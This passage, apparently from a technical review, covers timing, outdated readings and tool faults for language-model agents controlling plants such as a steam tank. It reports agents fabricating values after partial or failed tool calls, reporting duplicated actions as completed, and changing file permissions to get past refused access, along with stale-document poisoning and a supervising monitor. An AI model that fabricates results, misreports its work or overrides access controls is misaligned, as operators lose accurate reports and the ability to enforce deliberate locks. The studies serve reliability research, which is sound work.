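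The method also changes how the model fails. On the unfamiliar version of Frogger, with 50 tokens per step, the model trained in a game that waits for each move lost every run because a car hit the frog while the model was still reasoning. A model trained with its reasoning strictly cut off at the token limit always moved in time, but it made a fatal wrong move in 76% of runs and won 24%. The model trained with the full method won 69%. At 400 tokens per step, the cut-off model won 97% and the full-method model won 95%. A cut-off that ruined R1's play can therefore work for a model trained with it, as long as the limit is not too tight.

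AgileThinker did poorly in this study, earning an average of 18% of the maximum reward on the unfamiliar versions. But the conditions were very different from those in which it had succeeded. The earlier success used DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which each have 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), while this study used Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion. Schneider and colleagues also built their AgileThinker from the model trained in a game that waits for the agent, so that model had never practised acting under time pressure.

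The token budgets differ even more. Schneider and colleagues allowed 50 to 400 tokens per step, so their largest budget was a tenth of the smallest in Wen and colleagues' study. It was also below the 500 tokens that were too few for AgileThinker's fast model alone. This comparison is only rough, because a small model trained on simple boards may need fewer tokens. The results support training when a small model has to act within a few hundred tokens, but they do not show which approach is better for a large model with several minutes per decision.

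This kind of training also requires control over the clock, which Schneider and colleagues note is impossible in the physical world. Developers could slow down a digital twin instead, but the model would then learn any errors in the twin's timing.

### The best speed depends on the task

A designer can also choose a faster model, but its output is usually worse. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, using simulated share trading and the fighting game Street Fighter. They used versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They also compressed the models by storing numbers with fewer bits, which makes a model faster but less accurate.

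The trading simulation uses second-by-second prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares from one day in August 2024, and gives faster agents better prices. The largest model nevertheless did best. In its standard compressed form, it answered in 0.80 seconds and earned 23.1% in the simulated day. Further compressing a fifth of its layers cut the response time to 0.71 seconds and raised the return to 26.5%. When two fifths were further compressed, the return fell to 12.9%, and with three fifths the model earned nothing. These returns depend on the simulation's pricing rules and do not indicate what a real trader could earn.

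The seven-billion-parameter model lost 3.3% when it answered in 0.62 seconds and 12.9% when compression cut its response time to 0.39 seconds. Kang and colleagues suggest that faster responses can increase losses when the decisions are poor.

In Street Fighter, a model with three billion parameters won most often, with a response time of 0.195 seconds. The 1.5-billion-parameter version responded in 0.142 seconds but chose worse moves. Its extra speed didn't help, because the game carries out only about five actions a second. Similarly, if a valve in an industrial plant takes five seconds to move, making the decision a tenth of a second faster makes little difference.

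Longer reasoning creates the same trade-off within a single model. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated smartphone with 101 tools for messages, calendars, taxis and other everyday tasks. Simulated time keeps passing while the model writes. In one task, the agent asks colleagues who will order a taxi and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

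OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, can reason at several levels of effort. On tasks that mainly required carrying out many steps in the right order, more effort helped. On the time-sensitive tasks it hurt:

| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Multi-step tasks solved | Time-sensitive tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the models' response time, GPT-5 at high effort solved 34.4% of the time-sensitive tasks, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Delay was a major cause of failure, but GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the tasks without it. The test program contributed to some of these failures because it carried out one action at a time, while some tasks required several at once.

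### Scores of late-2026 models

Newer models do better but are still unreliable. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 30 web tasks and 20 games, such as booking a cinema seat before someone else takes it or winning a live auction. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 44% of the tasks in the best single run, and at high effort it solved 36% of them in all three of its runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged about 16%.

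Tang and colleagues tested six of the models, not including GPT-6 Astra, under three clocks. With the clock paused during reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each solved 70% of the tasks at high effort. With the real clock running, they solved 14% and 24%. The third clock advanced one second for every 64 tokens generated, regardless of server speed, and the two models solved 30% and 34%. Slow servers therefore account for only part of the loss.

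Some models do much better when they can generate more tokens per simulated second. At low effort, Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 24% of the tasks at 64 tokens per second and 58% at 128. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed, solving 34% and 32%. A faster server could therefore greatly improve one agent without helping another.

More reasoning helped all six models while the clock was paused. Tang and colleagues tested nine models in real time at low and high effort. Averaged over three runs, high effort reduced the success rate of six models, and the other three gained at most 1.3 percentage points. Many newer models thus show a milder form of the pattern that Froger and colleagues found in GPT-5.

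Tang and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra assign a main cause to each of 2,326 failed runs. It attributed 41% to poor handling of time:

- In 19% of the failures, the model reasoned past the point at which it could still act. In the board game Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted a ten-second limit and then spent 12.5 seconds on its first move, repeatedly checking coordinates.
- In 13%, it waited when it should have acted or acted when it should have waited.
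- In 9%, it missed a change. GPT-5.6 Sol closed two cancelled cruises to new bookings, and an update later reopened one of them. The model received the new screen six seconds after the update but moved on, leaving the cancelled cruise open for booking.

Designers may not be able to solve the problem with fresher data, since the model in the cruise example failed even though it had the correct information. The percentages are less certain than the examples because an AI model assigned the causes and gave each run only one.

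People who attempted the same tasks acted every 0.87 seconds on average and succeeded in 72% of the games, while the best agent succeeded in 32%. On the web tasks, which have detailed rules, people succeeded 7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52%. An agent may therefore be a better substitute for an operator who has to apply a complicated procedure than for one who has to react quickly.

### Moving the slow reasoning out of the live loop

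*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on six types of games and found an even sharper contrast between good decisions and timely ones. GPT-6.1-sol needed about 19 seconds per response, while Jev, a model that only picks from a list of options, needed about half a second. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. Speed alone was not enough for a high score, since no model averaged more than 16.6.

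A delay of less than a second can make a safe action fatal. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the software sent the model the state of the game. The model took 0.82 seconds to answer, but the snake moved every 0.67 seconds. By the time the answer arrived, the snake had moved down, and turning left took it into a deadly object.

Pan and colleagues then used GPT-6.1-sol as a coach. Between games, it studied Jev's failures, tried other moves in paused copies of the games, and wrote short rules for Jev. Jev played without the coach, so the coaching added no delay during games. The software adopted new rules only if they raised the score in separate validation games. After two rounds of coaching, Jev's average score on the test games rose from 13.5 to 24.2.

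One round raised Jev's average to 19.4 when both the coach and Jev practiced, but left it at 13.1 when the coach wrote rules after only studying the failures. The rules also helped a model called StartLux 4B, whose average rose from 12.2 to 25.1, though most of that gain came from a single game in which its score rose from 2 to 65.

This approach resembles the offline design in Du and Chan's survey, in which a language model writes controller code that engineers can check before it runs. Both suit situations that someone has foreseen. This approach also needs copies of the situation that the coach can reset and replay, and Pan and colleagues note that these may not be available for physical processes. Someone would then have to supply a simulator, and its quality would limit how good the rules could be.

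### The time that tokens leave out

Counting tokens makes experiments repeatable, but it covers only the time the model spends writing. In the steam-tank example, planning took 14 of the 35 seconds. A token clock would leave out the other 21 seconds, so a designer who relied on it would think the agent was more than twice as fast as it was.

The games also give the model a current description of the situation, so the agents tested by Wen, Schneider, Kang, Pan and their colleagues do not have to find the right document or wait for a slow database. The smartphone tasks are closer to retrieval work because agents have to search messages, contacts and files with tools. But Froger and colleagues excluded server outages and rate limits from the simulated time, and in a plant these could cause the occasional long delays that make an agent miss a hard deadline.

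Tool speed can change which model performs best. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how long tools took to respond. Smaller models did better with fast tools because they could make more attempts in the same time, while larger models did better with slow tools because they made better use of each call. They also found that existing models did not adapt their reasoning to the time available, and that reinforcement learning with time budgets improved this.

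In the steam-tank example, the simulation is slow and there is time for only one retry, so a small model could not make up for weak plans with many quick attempts. The larger model may be the better choice, as long as its planning leaves enough time to run the simulation.

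## Experiments on outdated readings and outdated documents

Once the harness adds a tool result to the model's text, the result usually stays there until the task ends. A line that gives the tank's temperature as 76 °C looks the same after ten minutes as it did after ten seconds. Unless the harness adds a time stamp, the model cannot tell from the text how old the reading is.

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, call an observation stale if it is still in the agent's text but a new read of the same source would return something different. In their example, an agent reads that an online shop ships orders of 100 or more for free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50, and the agent still answers that an order of 60 does not qualify.

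This definition suits files, which stay the same until someone edits them. A temperature changes slightly with almost every measurement, so nearly every reading from a plant would soon count as stale. For control, it matters more whether the reading's error is large enough to change the decision.

### When a reading is too old

If the designer knows how fast a quantity can change and how large an error the decision can tolerate, the limit is a simple division:

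maximum data age = tolerance / fastest rate of change

Suppose the agent in the steam-tank example needs to know the temperature to within 2 °C. With the valve stuck, the tank warms by 0.1 °C a second, so a reading stays accurate enough for 20 seconds. But the reading has to stay accurate until the action takes effect, and the agent's decision time is 35 seconds. Even a new reading is 15 seconds too old when the inflow rises. Taking readings more often cannot fix this, so the agent has to plan from the digital twin's prediction.

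In normal operation, the same tank might drift by at most 0.01 °C a second. The limit is then 200 seconds, so a reading can be up to 165 seconds old when the agent starts. If the valve stuck, this limit would be ten times too long. It is safer to base the limit on the fastest drift that a fault could cause.

A reading's age must be calculated from the sensor's own time stamp, because a frozen data server returns the same old value for every request. The formula also fails for values that change abruptly, such as the position of a valve that a technician closes or a limit that an engineer edits. For those, the agent needs to be notified of the change or to check the value again just before it acts.

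### Whether models know when to look again

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models can judge when to repeat a tool call. Their benchmark, TicToc, has 76 scenarios, sorted by how quickly the data change. Each conversation has three versions that differ only in how much time passes before the user's last question.

| Data change | Scenarios | Examples | Average short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
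|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 29 | Baggage rules, chemical safety sheets | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Now and then | 25 | Hotel rooms, tide heights | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Quickly | 22 | Share orders, intensive-care monitors | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

GPT-4o wrote the conversations from hand-written examples, and 1,864 of them passed the quality checks. The agent could answer each conversation's final question from an earlier tool result or call a tool again. At least five students or paid online workers chose the better option for each version of a conversation. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 versions, out of 5,592, on which the judges clearly favoured one option: a new call in 1,112 and a direct answer in 1,904.

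The score averages how often the model called a tool when people wanted a call and how often it refrained when they did not. A model that always calls a tool scores 50%, the same as guessing. Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models, including several from OpenAI and from the open Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. Without time stamps, the best model scored just above 55%. With a time stamp on every message, no model exceeded 65%. Stating the elapsed time outright, as in "2 minutes passed", added at most four percentage points and made no difference to most models.

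Without time stamps, the OpenAI and Qwen models mostly relied on old results, while Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B called a tool almost every time. Adding time stamps made most models call tools more often, so they caught more outdated results but also repeated more calls needlessly. The score counts a needless call and a missed one equally, although in the steam-tank example a needless reading would take two seconds and a missed one could leave several degrees of warming undetected.

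Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when a similar amount of time had passed. They may be estimating elapsed time from the number of messages. That could be dangerous in a plant, where an agent may exchange few messages during a quiet night and then trust a reading from hours before. Longer reasoning hardly helped. The Qwen3 models' input included time stamps, but the models quoted one in fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces.

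A general reminder that time passes had little or no effect. Detailed instructions, with examples of when to call a tool, substantially improved OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models. Further training worked better. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the responses people preferred over the alternatives. They trained five open models with up to eight billion parameters on 50 scenarios and tested them on the other 26. All five improved greatly on these unfamiliar scenarios.

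TicToc measures agreement with the expectations of people who were not required to be plant operators. It does not measure whether the data had really changed. Where the rates of change are known, a designer can instead have the harness calculate a maximum age for each reading and read the sensor again once the reading reaches that age.

### Warning the model or replacing the value

Newer models still have trouble with outdated results. Liu and colleagues asked three models from 2026 to answer 40 questions from files. The files at first contained a false statement, but the software restored the correct text as soon as the agent had read it, without telling the agent. All three models answered every question correctly when the files were right from the start, so any errors came from the outdated text.

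| What the software did after the change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 37.5% | 60% |
| Sent an alert that the file had changed | 65% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Made the agent compare old and new text | 90% | 77.5% | 95% |
| Updated the old text, or removed it and required a new read | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last method also used the fewest tokens of the four, and for Claude Sonnet 5 it used less than half as many as the comparison. This makes it attractive under time pressure, but it depends on software that detects every change. In this test, the same program made the edits and reported them. An agent that monitors a plant may also need the old reading to see a trend. The harness should then label the old reading with its age and put the current value beside it.

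Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, found an even larger difference between reminding the agent and showing it the current value. Their agent had to book a clinic appointment, and the location changed after the agent had seen it. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 runs when the confirmation page gave no further information. A reminder with a link to the original page raised this to 2, and showing the current location raised it to 15.

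The same model did much better on an insurance claims task in which the payment limit changed partway through. It checked the limit again unprompted and succeeded in all ten runs. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in one of ten runs, but in nine of ten when the approval page displayed the current policy. A model's habit of checking in one task is therefore weak evidence that it will check in another. For a plant, these results are a reason to show the current measurements next to the proposed command.

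### Checking again at the moment of action

Even a value that was current when the model decided can change before the command goes through. Databases have long dealt with this by attaching a condition to an update. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested such conditions on 16 operations in computer infrastructure, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. They introduced some changes that made the agent's action unsafe and others that were harmless. Without a check, models that always went ahead acted unsafely in 41.7% of cases, a figure that depends on how many harmful changes the test included.

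One check rejects the action if the record's version number has changed since the agent read it. It stopped every unsafe action in the main tests, but it also blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after a harmless change. In a plant, where measurements change constantly, such a check could block almost every action. Another check tests only the facts that make the action safe. For the tank, it might allow the agent to set the inflow to 45 only if the temperature is above 75 °C and the drain is open. This check also stopped every unsafe action in the main tests and blocked none of the actions that were still safe after a harmless change, but it missed all five of the added hazards that its conditions did not cover.

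When Phi-4-mini had to copy the version number into its request, it wrote a different number 43.7% of the time, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe changes despite the check. When the harness kept the number, no unsafe changes occurred. The harness should probably also keep the time stamps for sensor readings, for the same reason.

A database can test a condition and make the change in one indivisible step, but when a valve takes five seconds to move, the condition can change during the movement, and no such check can prevent that.

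Most of these tests also end with a single answer or action, so they do not show how a plant would respond to it. Reusing an old reading does no harm if the value is still within tolerance, but in the earlier level-control example, old readings made the swings grow. Counting wrong answers does not distinguish harmless mistakes from harmful ones.

### Superseded procedures

Documents also change, though more slowly than measurements. In *Operational Runbooks as Living Documents*, D'Antonio, Xie and Guo (2026) tracked a collection of instructions that engineers at Amazon Web Services use to handle faults in computer systems. In 17 weeks, the collection grew from 57 to 78 documents through 28 reviewed changes. At that pace, a search index rebuilt every four weeks would be missing six or seven changes just before each rebuild.

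In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) show how similarity search can pick the wrong edition. For a question about version 2.0 of a programming tool, the correct page ranked last of seven because the later editions described a setting that version 2.0 did not have. They tested retrieval on 869 questions about software manuals, which are the closest of these collections to a plant's technical documents. Ordinary similarity search led to correct answers 34 to 58% of the time, depending on the language model, but only 21 to 26% of the time on amended British laws.

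With GPT-5.4-mini, accuracy on the software manuals rose from 40.5% with ordinary search to 85.5% when the software first identified the document and version in question and then searched only there. The full system also stored a list of the changes between editions, and reached 94.4%. Such a list is useful because no single edition records when a limit changed. Without it, about 88% of the wrong answers to questions about changes were silent failures, meaning confident claims instead of admissions of ignorance.

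Missing editions make such answers less precise. When Stuhlmann and colleagues kept only 26% of the editions, the system named the exact edition in which a change occurred 20% of the time, down from 82%. But in 85% of cases it still correctly identified the remaining editions just before and after the change. An agent with an incomplete archive should therefore report that range.

Sorting by date is simpler, but it leaves the old text in place. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 468 facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. Similarity search put an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. Placing the newer of the two best matches first raised the share of questions with the current version on top from 46% to 92.5%. However, the old version usually remained among the results, and one of the two language models that read them did worse than before. In another comparison,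 two systems always put the same statement first, but only one had deleted the old versions. When the statements carried no dates, the models were 30 and 66 percentage points more accurate with results from the system that had deleted the old versions.

Deleting old versions requires software that recognises when two records describe the same thing. A method that matched full names put the current fact first 97% of the time, but only 17% when later records used short forms of the names. Maintenance logs have the same problem if the same pump is "P-101A" in one entry and "the feed pump" in the next.

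Sorting by date can also be a mistake. Stuhlmann and colleagues note that two versions of the programming language Python came out on the same day. Similarly, a plant may have two production lines with different drains, and the newest procedure may apply to only one of them.

### How models treat an outdated document

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 recommendations in medicine, law, software and platform policy that official sources had later reversed. When a model answered a question correctly on its own, they gave it a document with the old recommendation. With neutral wording, the document turned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's into wrong ones. When they also instructed the models to follow the document over their own knowledge if the two conflicted, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The newer GPT-5.5 also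 changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

Designers of plant agents want the agent to follow written procedures, but the instruction to do so works equally well for current and outdated documents. The models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100% of trials. A plant agent may be more vulnerable to outdated documents than these tests suggest, because a model may know current medical advice from its training, but not that a particular tank now has a narrower drain.

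"Valid until 12 March 2026" is a much better label than "issued in 2019", provided that somebody records the end date. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same document and dated the question either before or after the document's advice was withdrawn. The dates alone changed the answers only slightly. When the text stated when the advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

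Ahmed and colleagues also tested a re-ranking method that favoured recent documents. It reduced these errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate and had little effect when dates were missing. Wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top of the ranking.

*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes an assistant for a particle detector at CERN that would handle outdated documents before any search. Experts would give every procedure a validity period and remove it or mark it as obsolete when a new one replaces it. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, describe a similar rule for an assistant at two gas power plants. After each change to the control system, software rebuilds the whole index from the official export, so records from different revisions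 never mix. For a plant with seven controllers, the rebuild takes less than 30 seconds.

### The delay added by retrieval

The search itself is usually fast. In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026), a fixed retrieval process spent at most 5% of its time on searching and 2% on re-ranking. Nearly all the rest went into model calls that reworded the question and wrote the answer. Letting the model direct the search took 1.5 times as long on average.

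Fu and Gabriel measured a larger difference with their power-plant assistant. They asked it 40 questions about the plant's control logic, three times each, using the same model and data. The measured times include writing the answer.

| | Model plans each search | Fixed search plans |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 14.2 s | 4.8 s |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | 108.6 s | 12.7 s |
| Average database requests | 9.1 | 2.0 |
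| Average correctness, judged by an AI model | 85% | 94% |

A 108.6-second search alone would miss the steam tank's 90-second deadline. If retrieval took 12.7 seconds instead of the assumed 3, the first attempt and one retry would take 69.7 seconds, just under the 70 seconds after which the monitor in the earlier example hands control to the fallback.

Skipping the search may not eliminate very slow answers. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) compared two search methods with putting the whole document into the model's input. Using the whole document gave the lowest median time, 2.8 seconds compared with 3.6 and 4.0 for the search methods, but the average times did not differ significantly. The slowest answer with each method took between 47 and 60 seconds.

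For foreseeable alarms, a designer could have the harness fetch the right procedure in advance. When an alarm goes off, the harness would only need to confirm that its copy is still valid.

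## Fault-injection experiments: tool calls that fail or half succeed

Besides returning outdated readings, tool calls can fail outright, return only part of the data, or carry out a command without confirming it. Control theorists model a failed call as a lost packet, which leaves the previous settings in force. An agent, however, receives an error message or an incomplete table and then decides what to do next, and that decision can do more harm than the failure.

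Many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study on a live system, according to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a paper on communication between agents. Testers use fault injection instead. They place a layer of software between the agent and its tools, which passes every call through until the agent makes a particular one, such as the first query to a sales database. The layer then returns an error, removes half of the result or holds back the confirmation. Because the testers know the correct answer and what the call really did, they can tell a recovery from a mistake that looks like one.

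### Partial data and refused access

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a test environment called RetryRealistic. Its eight tools work on real files and databases, fetch data from a local web server, run commands and do arithmetic. Each of its 30 tasks has a second route to the answer, and the minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven, depending on the task. The researchers injected nine types of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared up half the time when the agent tried again. The other six types, such as refused access and incomplete results, persisted on every retry.

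Four agents made 2,100 runs with a planned fault. Each run counted as correct, an honest failure, or a fabrication. In an honest failure, the agent reported that it could not get the data or gave no result. In a fabrication, it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. DeepSeek-V4 was correct in 68% of runs and fabricated a value in 5.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often, in 63%, but fabricated in 19%. The larger of two Llama 3.1 models was correct in 33% and fabricated in 19%, and the smaller one was correct in 19% and fabricated in 26%.

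The type of fault mattered too. The table shows six of the nine, averaged over the four agents.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the data arrives | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Access refused | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

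Refused access produced the fewest correct answers, but it is the safer fault for a plant because the harness can switch to the fallback when the agent reports that it failed. A fabricated answer goes on to the gate like any other proposal.

The 38% is probably too low for data that is actually damaged, because in 84 of the 307 runs in which this fault fired, it changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. All these percentages cover only runs in which a fault occurred.

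In a separate test, Kaynar and colleagues let the agents change file permissions. DeepSeek's share of correct answers after refused access rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. This skill would be worrying in a plant, where a refusal may be deliberate, for example because a valve is locked while a technician works on it.

### How damaged data gets through

In one run, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because the tool had returned only half of the rows. The agent had added those rows correctly. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, in which an agent accepts damaged data on first receiving it and bases its answer on it. In 91% of runs with faults that damaged the data, agents repeated the affected call at most once.

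A partial result could similarly mislead the agent about the steam tank, which warms from 70 to 76 °C in the minute before 14:00. If the agent asks at 14:00 for the last two minutes of readings and receives only the first half, it sees a steady 70 °C. Every value is genuine and has the right time stamp, but the minute in which the valve stuck is missing.

To test whether the content of a tool's response causes fabrication, the researchers changed only the response and kept the tasks and the affected call the same. Models fabricated in 35% of runs after receiving partial data, about 20% after a valid but empty result, and 16% after an explicit refusal. The gap was small for the smallest model, which fabricated in 33% of runs even after a refusal.

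Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured whether agents notice faults. Six models ran 1,920 trials of office, travel, trading and vehicle tasks. When a tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of trials. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%, they did so in 59%. The 59% overstates how well they detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 27% of cases in which the call had worked. Agents can recognize an explicit error just by reading the message, but they need an expectation to compare a wrong value with.

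Instructing models to be more careful helped little. Kraishan told two of the models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, but they detected no more of the wrong values. When Kaynar and colleagues instructed models never to invent data, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but it did not fall when the data was incomplete.

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps agents handle faults. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, fabrication rose to 25.6%. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families and found that the reasoning models noticed faults 9 percentage points less often, changed their next action more often and recovered no better. These results need not conflict, because Kaynar and colleagues kept the model the same, while Kraishan compared models with different training and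 counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it.

Using a larger model does not reliably help either. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) tested OpenAI's open models with 20 and 120 billion parameters. Faults cut the average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model did not keep a larger share of its normal score. In Mazumder and Lia's *AgentCheck* (2026), the best of five agents passed 105 of 120 fault scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent there too, with agents confidently using incorrect outputs.

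### Checking the answer against the data

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a supervisor called the Monitor, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents. Once an error appears, the Monitor reviews every further step and can give advice, such as to stop repeating a call that will never succeed. When the agent submits its final answer, four checks follow:

- Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and rejects the answer if it finds none of them.
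- If the answer contains no value that code can check, the agent has to restate its result.
- If the answer is a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the retrieved rows.
- In the remaining cases, a language model judges whether the agent has answered a different question.

After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer once. An earlier version simply asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

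With the Monitor, correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the last check, correct recovery was 54.7% and fabrication was 13.4%. Claude Haiku gained less than the others because it fabricated less but also gave fewer correct answers.

The Monitor helped least against partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38% to 32%. It never acted in 224 of 324 such runs because no error had appeared. Recalculating the answer in code does not help either, because adding up the same half of the rows gives $32,000 again and the check passes.

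A check for this fault has to examine the data before the agent uses it, and Kraishan recommends validating values at that point. For the tank, the harness could check that a two-minute series contains the expected number of readings and that the last one is recent. The check needs no language model, but someone has to specify what a complete result looks like for each tool.

### Commands with an unknown outcome

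A failed reading leaves the plant unchanged, but after a failed command the agent may not know whether the plant has changed. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) distinguish four cases in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, and the table adds examples from the steam tank.

| Case | Example |
|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch: the command takes effect, but the confirmation does not arrive | The setpoint changes, but the agent receives an error |
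| Delayed visibility: a new reading still shows the old state | The controller has the new setpoint, but the data server shows the old one |
| Partial success: only some of the changes take effect | The inflow rises, but the drain does not open further |
| Conflict: someone else has changed the state since the agent last read it | An operator has switched the controller to manual, so the command fails |

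Whether an agent can safely retry a command after a timeout depends, as with the tank's inflow earlier, on how the command is worded. Suppose the setpoint is 70 °C and the agent is trying to raise it to 75 °C. If it sends "raise by 5 degrees" and the controller makes the change but the confirmation is lost, a retry raises the setpoint to 80 °C. A third attempt would raise it to 85 °C, where the interlock trips. If the agent sends "set to 75" instead, the setpoint is 75 °C after one, two or three attempts.

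A command is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. In symbols, f(f(x)) = f(x). "Set to 75" is the function f(x) = 75, which is idempotent. "Raise by 5" is f(x) = x + 5, which is not idempotent because applying it twice gives x + 10.

A command that is safe to repeat can still be unsafe when it arrives late. Suppose "set to 75" is delayed in the network, an operator lowers the setpoint to 65 °C, and the old command then arrives and overrides the operator. An expiry time or a condition such as "only if the setpoint is still 70" would prevent this.

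Some actions, such as adding two litres of catalyst, have no target value. For these, the sender can attach an idempotency key, a label it reuses when it repeats the command. The receiver records the keys it has processed and ignores any command that repeats one. This works only if the receiving equipment supports keys.

Mansoor and colleagues combine keys with checks in a wrapper, a layer of ordinary code around each tool call. After an unclear response, the wrapper waits briefly and reads the state of the target. If the intended result is there, the wrapper reports success. If the result is missing, it resends the command once with the same key. If the reading is inconclusive, it does not resend.

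The check has to cover every intended effect. For the tank, a setpoint of 75 °C shows only that the command arrived. The wrapper would also have to read the mode and the valve position to check that the controller is in automatic mode and that the valve can move.

The researchers tested this on two simulated office tasks, activating a customer account and recording an invoice, with 25 runs per setting. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20% in the customer task and from 76% to 20% in the invoice task. Success in the customer task rose from 64% to 100%. The comparison favours the wrapper, because the researchers instructed the ordinary agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys.

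In a separate trial, a version that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for the full wrapper and 58% for blind retries. The difference between 80% and 72% may be due to chance, but most of the benefit seems to come from the check.

### Commands that arrive after the check

Capable models often check whether a command took effect before repeating it, even without a wrapper. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 simulated episodes of tasks such as billing customers and deploying software. When a command had taken effect and only the confirmation was missing, the six strongest models repeated it in just 0.5% of episodes because they checked first. With the same models, duplicates occurred in 56% of episodes when the command was still on its way and in 74% when the network delivered it twice.

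Checking the log cannot always tell an agent whether to resend a command. Suppose the command to add catalyst times out and the log shows no addition. The command may never have arrived, or it may be waiting in a queue, and the agent cannot tell which. If the agent never resends it, the tank may get no catalyst. If the agent resends it and the original then arrives, the tank gets both doses, four litres in total. Li proves that checking cannot guarantee exactly one execution unless there is a known limit on how long a command can remain pending.

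Waiting before checking works where such a limit exists. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking executed each action exactly once in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited one hour did so in only 84%. Even the 120-second wait is too long for the steam tank, whose interlock trips after 90 seconds.

Keys do not require this wait. When Li added them to every command that was otherwise unsafe to repeat, the models used them in 98% of episodes and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from models that sent the first attempt without a key or invented a new key for the second. The harness should keep track of the key, as it should the version numbers that models miscopied in the tests by Zheng and colleagues.

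Some safeguards increased errors. Automatically retrying failed calls, as many standard libraries do, cut the share of episodes without missing or duplicate actions from 72% to 50%. Another software layer told the model that the software would check before any retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked a human for help less often, and its duplicates from late commands rose from 50% to 71%, because the check could not detect commands in transit either.

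Most of these errors were silent failures. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so an operator who read only the report would have no reason to investigate.

Preventing duplicate actions does not show whether an action took effect. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent's software at chosen moments. One version used keys and a log but did not check the target's own records after the restart. It produced no duplicates, but all 100 commands that had taken effect just before a crash remained unresolved. The full system resolved such cases but completed actions at about a seventh of the simplest version's rate. It also did not close an action without a saved record, so faults in saving records left 75 of 100 trials unresolved. In a plant, a full disk could therefore prevent the agent from confirming a valve change that has already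 happened.

### Finding another route

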